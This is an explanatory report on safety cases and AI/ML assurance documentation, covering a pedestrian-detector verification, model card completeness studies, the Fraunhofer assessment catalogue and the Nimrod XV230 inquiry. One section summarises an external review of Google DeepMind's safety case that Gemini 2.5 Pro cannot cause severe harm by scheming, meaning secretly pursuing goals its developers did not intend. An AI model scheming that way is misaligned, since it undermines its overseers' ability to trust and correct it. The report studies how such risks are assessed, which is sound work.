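In the project's internal review, reviewers first read the specifications separately, each from an assigned perspective, and then compared their findings. The team used the overlap between their lists to estimate how much work remained. The reviewers who had found problems also checked the corrections. One company led the model's development and another led its verification, using computer-generated figures that the developers had set aside.

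Borg and colleagues report that the component met all its requirements on 208,884 verification images. But they published enough for an outsider to compare the requirements with the results and find problems.

One requirement sets a 1% limit on the share of sequences in which the component misses a pedestrian in more than one of five consecutive images. The verification report uses a limit of 3%. With the anomaly filter on, the share was 2.3%, which passes the test but violates the requirement.

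For objects within 80 metres, the filter cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Nearly all the additional misses were of men. Over all distances, misses rose from 54 to 2,600 for men and from 74 to 87 for women. All the "men" in this test were the same computer-generated construction worker, so the filter may have treated work clothes as an anomaly. The result is therefore weak evidence about men in general, but it could be an important warning about road workers.

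A reviewer should not exaggerate this problem. False braking can also kill, and the driver can do little about it, so some additional misses may be acceptable. SMIRK braked in all four of the main driving scenarios with the construction worker. The finished system also switches the filter off for objects closer than 10 metres, where the filter is very unreliable. The reviewer should still ask for a written justification of the trade-off.

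The simulated car braked in all 25 main pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two, where the pedestrian started only 15 and 20 metres away. Both tests count as passes because the requirement is to brake when a collision is imminent, not to prevent every collision. This is reasonable if no braking could have stopped the car in time, but someone who reads only "all tests passed" would not expect two collisions.

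The required accuracy of 93% comes from an illustrative example in AMLAS. Borg and colleagues checked it in a feasibility study and in system tests. A feasibility study mainly shows that a model can reach 93%, so a reviewer would still want a calculation of how often the model may miss a pedestrian. A smaller problem is that the table linking the component's requirements to its data requirements omits one of the 20 data requirements, the one that calls for both positive and negative examples.

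The paper states the larger limits openly. SMIRK must never run in a real vehicle, the safety case does not cover deliberate attacks, and all the children in the simulator's catalogue are boys and all the road workers are men. Borg and colleagues also warn that simulated data are especially weak as examples of non-pedestrians, since the team used plain shapes such as cones and pyramids.

ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when a vehicle's functions work as designed, was still a draft when the project used it. ISO published it later in 2022, and a team repeating the exercise today could also use ISO/PAS 8800. Developers have since begun to write safety cases for general-purpose AI models.

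### An external review of a Google DeepMind safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was not capable of causing severe harm by *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published documents and illustrates how missing records limit what a reviewer can conclude.

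The reviewers found no structured hazard log. Google DeepMind described three threats in prose, without a traceable record of causes, consequences and severity. It did not argue that this list was complete, and it set no numerical target for the risk. Without a target, the reviewers could not determine how strong the evidence needed to be. The company described its tests in detail but did not link them to specific safety requirements.

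The safety case also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own thresholds, such as losses above $1 billion. It did not make clear whether it covered only the model or the tools and software around it as well. The reviewers' other criticisms included the lack of measurable conditions under which the case would stop being valid.

The reviewers saw only what Google DeepMind had published. The missing records may exist inside the company, but a reviewer cannot use them to support a claim if the company does not show them. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. Barrett and colleagues praise the case as unusually explicit and attribute its gaps to the state of the field.

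A ship file that follows NI692 could still receive two of the review's main criticisms. It would contain something like a hazard log, but the note requires neither a completeness argument nor a numerical risk target.

The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. Few companies would pay for this much work on a camera that only gives warnings. But when the reviewers first read the case separately, their combined notes already contained many of the concerns they later developed, and the more experienced reviewers noticed more. So for a smaller system, a few days of separate reading by two experienced people may be a good start.

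### Recording doubts

Safety engineers use the term *defeater* for a doubt that would undermine a claim if justified. It can contradict the claim directly, as a series of missed boats in the log would. It can also weaken the evidence for the claim without contradicting it, for example if all the test encounters took place in calm seas.

A reviewer should attach each doubt to the claim, assumption or piece of evidence that it affects. The company can then answer the doubt with new evidence or narrow the claim. For the doubt about calm seas, the company could test the detector in swell or restrict its use to calm weather. A doubt that remains is called a *residual doubt*. For safety-critical systems, Barrett and colleagues recommend that someone assess, communicate and accept the risk from each residual doubt. Google DeepMind listed several doubts about its own case but neither quantified the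 remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

The company should keep answered doubts in the file with the reasons for closing them. If it closed the doubt about calm seas because the ship sailed only in sheltered waters, a new route across the North Sea reopens that doubt.

Several small doubts can matter more together than separately, so the reviewers also wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments against important parts of the safety case. For the vessel detector, a counter-case could argue that the ship is less safe with the detector than without it. It would combine the officers' loss of practice, the increase in night passages and the boats that both the detector and the radar tend to miss. If the company cannot answer this argument, a good test score is not enough for approval.

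### Should confidence have a number?

Engineers disagree about whether to express confidence in a safety case as a number. Zhou and Chen describe both qualitative and quantitative ways of analysing uncertainty. One quantitative method compares how likely the evidence *E* would be if the claim *C* were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false:

$$\text{Strength of the evidence} = \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

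A reviewer may want to know whether the vessel detector misses 1% of small boats or 5%. A detector that misses 1% has a 22% chance of completing 149 encounters without a miss, while one that misses 5% has a 0.05% chance. The result is therefore about 470 times more likely with the better detector, which seems like overwhelming evidence for the 1% rate.

If there is a 10% chance that the test was too easy, so that the worse detector would pass as often as the better one, the ratio drops from 470 to about 10. At a 30% chance, it drops to about 3. By this calculation, checking whether the test was realistic is worth far more than adding encounters of the same kind. But the reviewer has no data on this probability and has to guess it, and the result depends almost entirely on the guess.

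Barrett and colleagues decided against publishing such numbers because they considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. A more exact calculation would also not settle the main disagreement, which was about whether the tests measured the right abilities. They used five verbal categories instead, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

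Verbal ratings also hide guesses, since "moderate" may mean 60% to one reviewer and 90% to another. Numerical ratings can show how small doubts about individual claims add up. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims and the reviewer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. In practice the claims are rarely independent, so the 60% is itself uncertain.

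A sensible compromise is to use numbers for things the company has counted, such as missed boats, and give reasons in words for the rest. When a probability is a guess, the reviewer should show how the conclusion changes over a plausible range of values. The reviewer can also ask the company which part of its argument it considers weakest, preferably after writing down their own answer.

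## Does the documentation make systems safer?

Documentation probably makes systems somewhat safer if the people who write it can still change the system, but nobody has measured its effect on accidents. The most informative evidence comes from two cases. In one, an assessment led researchers to rebuild a model. In the other, a military aircraft caught fire eighteen months after its owner accepted its safety case.

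### What would count as an answer?

The most convincing study would be a randomised trial. Some companies would write the full set of documents, others would spend the same amount on other safety work, and researchers would count the accidents in each group. The amounts have to be equal because money spent on documents can't be spent on other safety measures. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, argue that the useful question is whether, where, when and how safety cases are better than the alternatives.

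A trial comparing collision rates on ships with and without the documents would take too long to be practical. Suppose ships without the documents each average one collision per 100 years, and the documents halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4,700 ship-years in each group. With 20 ships per group, that would take about 235 years.

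Counting missed warnings would be faster. If the documents cut the vessel detector's miss rate from 4% to 2%, about 1,140 encounters per group would be enough to detect the change, and 20 ships have that many in 14 months. But ships that belong to one company share a detector and a safety department, so a good result might only mean that this company has better engineers. The researchers would need many companies, which according to Habli and colleagues would be hard to find because few safety cases are public, companies often cannot share data, funding is scarce, and managers are unlikely to pay for assuring the same system twice.

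Researchers therefore have to use indirect measures, such as whether an assessment changed the system, whether a structured argument helps reviewers find faults, or whether the documents are complete. Completeness is the easiest to measure but has the weakest connection to safety.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue

The AI Assessment Catalog from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is a detailed questionnaire covering fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried it on an art installation that shows a film and changes how it continues based on the viewer's facial expression. A webcam films the viewer's face, and a neural network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise.

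The researchers worked mainly from articles, code and published results, and examined only reliability and fairness. They judged that the network worked well enough for its purpose, although its documentation and robustness tests were incomplete. They could not certify its fairness because its developers had defined no fairness measures or groups to compare. The catalogue gave the work a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use. The findings led to no changes because nobody maintained the software any more.

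Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the network so that they could test and improve it. Their first version was right about 54% of the time, roughly twice as often as random guessing. But its average confidence was only about 27%, just above the 25% minimum for the top answer when there are four choices. The confidence scores were therefore almost useless for separating reliable classifications from doubtful ones, which the accuracy figures had not shown. The researchers then enlarged the network, changed its training and added data.

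| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Labels for age, gender and race | None | On every image |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Unknown | 46% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that filling in a document can reveal a problem. Answering the catalogue's fairness questions required labels that did not exist, so the researchers added them and discovered how badly the network performed on older faces.

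The evidence that testing found a fault the document review missed is weaker than it looks. The rebuilt network has about 1,700 adjustable parameters, while the original has 15,640, according to the 2025 paper. The low confidence may therefore be a fault of the copy. The researchers acknowledge that the two networks may behave differently in some cases, but think this does not affect their findings about the process. They also changed the test images, so the two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable.

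The final assessment was also generous. The new network's average confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy, which suggests that it is now overconfident, yet the researchers counted the higher confidence only as an improvement. They passed the network on fairness although its accuracy for people aged 70 or over was far below the 60% they required overall. They explained that they had found no more images of older people and that older people are not the installation's main audience. They added that other uses would require a correction. An independent assessor might have limited the approval to viewers under 70.

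*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the catalogue as documentation-heavy but good at revealing missing records and unclear system boundaries. That judgement rests on the same earlier work, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Do structured arguments help reviewers?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that writing out an explicit argument is a useful way to stress-test a risk assessment and could help developers and outsiders find its shortcomings. This is plausible, but Habli and colleagues found very little research that tests such claims. The main study of effectiveness relied on earlier literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Reports from large projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Habli and colleagues work at the University of York, where much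 of the research on safety cases began, which makes their judgment that the evidence is poor somewhat more credible.

*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023), one of the few field studies, examined the first documented attempt to use safety cases in healthcare, at several sites. A case study can show how staff use the method, but not whether patients would have been just as safe without it.

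It is also unclear how far assessors agree. *Risk regulation and innovation*, a Hazards Forum report of a discussion among practitioners, records a complaint that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation. The complaint is based on impressions rather than measurements, but it is consistent with the fairness hazard analysis in which two analysts working separately had only about half of their hazards in common.

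An experiment on reviewers would be far cheaper than a trial on ships. Researchers could plant ten faults in a safety file, such as a test report for the wrong model version. Half of the reviewers would get the file with a structured argument, and the rest would get the same records without one. If the argument raised the share of faults found from 40% to 60%, about ten reviewers per group could be enough to detect the difference. In practice the study would need more reviewers, because some are much better than others.

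### How complete is ML documentation?

Most studies of completeness examine *model cards*, short documents that developers publish with a model to describe its purpose, data, test results and limits. Many are on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *ES-Trace* (2026) summarises a study of 32,111 cards by Liang and colleagues. The sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact were among the least complete.

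Estimates of how much model cards leave out vary widely. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that about 74% of 500 manually inspected cards contained no information about evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that over 90% of 100 cards included evaluation metrics, but more than 80% contained nothing on interpretability, or how people can understand a model's output. The two samples differ, and a card that names a metric may still leave out how the developers tested the model. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that popular models tend to have more complete cards, but documentation is worse in the task areas with the most models.

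A complete model card is not evidence of a good model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* found that some well-documented models performed well and others did not. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) warns that counting filled fields can overestimate documentation quality. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claim and how their models perform in independent use.

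Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and weekly downloads then rose. Downloads measure popularity, not safety, but the experiment shows that researchers can change documentation and observe the effects.

Medical devices are closer to safety-critical engineering. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 devices for transparency, and the average was 3.3 out of 17. More than half of the summaries gave no performance figure. In a 2024 review of 692 devices, Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the test patients. A hospital that relies on these summaries cannot tell whether a device suits its patients. The FDA may still have had the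 information, because manufacturers submit much more than they publish.

### The Nimrod accident

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system.

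The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years, until March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry report quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published its report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The report's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and describes what happened to the entry for the hot pipe, hazard H73:

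- The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did not properly assess H73. It left the hazard "open" and "unclassified", as it did with 40% and 30% of all the hazards respectively.
- At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.
- The Ministry of Defence's project team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated H73 "tolerable".
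- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of the manufacturer's reports.

The people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling system in about 1989, and roughly the first twenty years of flying could not have exposed its dangers. A hot-air duct had also burst in another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still being prepared, and Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a warning.

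*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in the aircraft's safety case, and that very few knew it existed. People who maintained the aircraft could have pointed out its history of fuel leaks, which went back to the 1970s.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the Nimrod accident. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) therefore treats the accident as support for safety cases, provided that people use them effectively. This defence can excuse any failure, because one can always say afterwards that people did the work badly. A fairer test is how often ordinary companies with ordinary deadlines do it well. Haddon-Cave's list of twelve common shortcomings in military safety cases suggests that many did not.

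However, a single accident cannot show how common such failures are, because there is no inquiry when a safety case prevents a fire on an aircraft.

### The same faults in ML documents

Several of the shortcomings on Haddon-Cave's list have possible counterparts in ML documentation:

| Military safety cases | ML documents |
|---|---|
| Authors argue that the system is safe instead of looking for ways it could be unsafe | NI692's sample entries describe safeguards as already in place |
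| Authors write only to comply | Software drafts the model card after development |
| Minor hazards get as much attention as catastrophic ones | Wrong labels and dangerous actions each get one row in NI692's sample list |
| Auditors check the process, not the substance | Completeness scores count filled sections |
| Operators have too little input | NI692 has no field for people consulted about impacts |

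The hardest of these faults to avoid is assuming the conclusion, because the format can encourage it. The top claim in a GSN diagram is usually that the system is safe, so the person drawing it starts by looking for evidence to support that claim. Haddon-Cave warned that such diagrams can become self-fulfilling, and he proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". He also agreed with two York researchers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and show where more work is needed. For the vessel detector, this would mean starting with the conditions in which it misses boats.

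The art installation's assessment, like the Nimrod's, passed with a serious gap still open. But its researchers published the poor result for older people and explained why they had accepted it. Readers can therefore disagree with them, a chance BAE Systems' customer did not get at the handover.

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) and *AdaQE-CG* describe software that drafts model cards. Such tools could fill many of the gaps the audits found, and software that copies results from a test log may make fewer mistakes than a tired engineer. However, Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by prompting engineers to understand their system better, which might not happen if software wrote them. It therefore seems sensible to let software copy the facts but have engineers write the hazards and the argument.

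### Costs and false assurance

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost the provider €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000. Verification could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5% to 9% of the price. Deployers would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight where it was needed. The Commission made these estimates before the final law and its harmonised standards existed, so the actual costs could be very different.

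These sums are small compared with the £60,000 for the vessel detector's new night images. The assessments were well worth the money if they revealed that the provider needed those images. If the provider already knew, it might have done better to spend the money on more images. The Nimrod's safety case shows that a large budget does not guarantee useful work.

False assurance is a more serious objection than cost, because a bad document can be worse than none. Khlaaf warns that AI developers who misuse terms from safety engineering can give people a false sense of safety. The Nimrod's project team had a false sense of safety because it believed that the analysis was complete. Nobody knows how often this happens elsewhere. A reviewer can reduce the danger by reading the evidence behind a few of the most serious entries. Anyone who read H73 would have seen that BAE Systems had not finished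 it.

Critics also argue that paperwork distracts from engineering. Practitioners in the Hazards Forum discussion felt that effort was shifting from achieving safety to demonstrating it. Sujan et al. (2016) describe similar criticism of a "tick-box" approach, and cite studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators. The objection is plausible but hard to judge without figures for how much engineering work the documents displace.

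Some critics would replace safety cases with detailed technical rules for each industry, which are easier to check. That works where engineers agree on what is safe, as they do on how thick a pressure vessel's wall must be. They often don't agree for machine learning. No rule specifies how many night images a ship detector needs, so the provider has to argue that it has enough.

### Finding problems, accountability and learning

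The Fraunhofer assessments support the claim that people find problems while writing, but they also show that this helps only if someone can still change the system. The 2025 assessment found faults that nobody could correct, and the 2026 one led to a better model. Timing also mattered for the Nimrod, because work on its safety case began about 30 years after the aircraft entered service. McDermid and Kelly consider it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that engineers should have written during development. A provider that starts its risk assessment when the model is finished has a milder version of the same problem.

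The evidence on accountability is mixed. The inquiry used records to trace hazard H73 from one organisation to the next and criticise particular people in each. But it could do so only after 14 people had died, and having to sign the documents had not made the signatories read them. A signature would mean more if the signatory also had to list the evidence they had examined.

The accident did lead to changes. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*. It also set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. The regulator's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod as an example in its chapter on common pitfalls, and the guide for inspectors from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes the inquiry's list of shortcomings. DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, credits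 the inquiry with far-reaching improvements in aviation safety. That is the ministry's view of its own reforms, and it would be more convincing with accident rates from before and after.

Organisations can also fail to learn from each other. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash criticised safety cases that were bureaucratic, driven by compliance and too often the work of outside consultants. It also found that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. Cullen's reports began to appear in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod's safety case started.

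A shipping company can check whether its own documents are useful without waiting for better research. It can record how many hours each assessment takes and which changes to the detector, its operating limits or the crew's training result from it. If an annual review takes 80 hours and never leads to a change, either the system needs no changes or the review is too superficial to identify them. The company could test the review by planting a known fault in the draft, such as results from an old version of the model, and seeing whether the reviewer notices.
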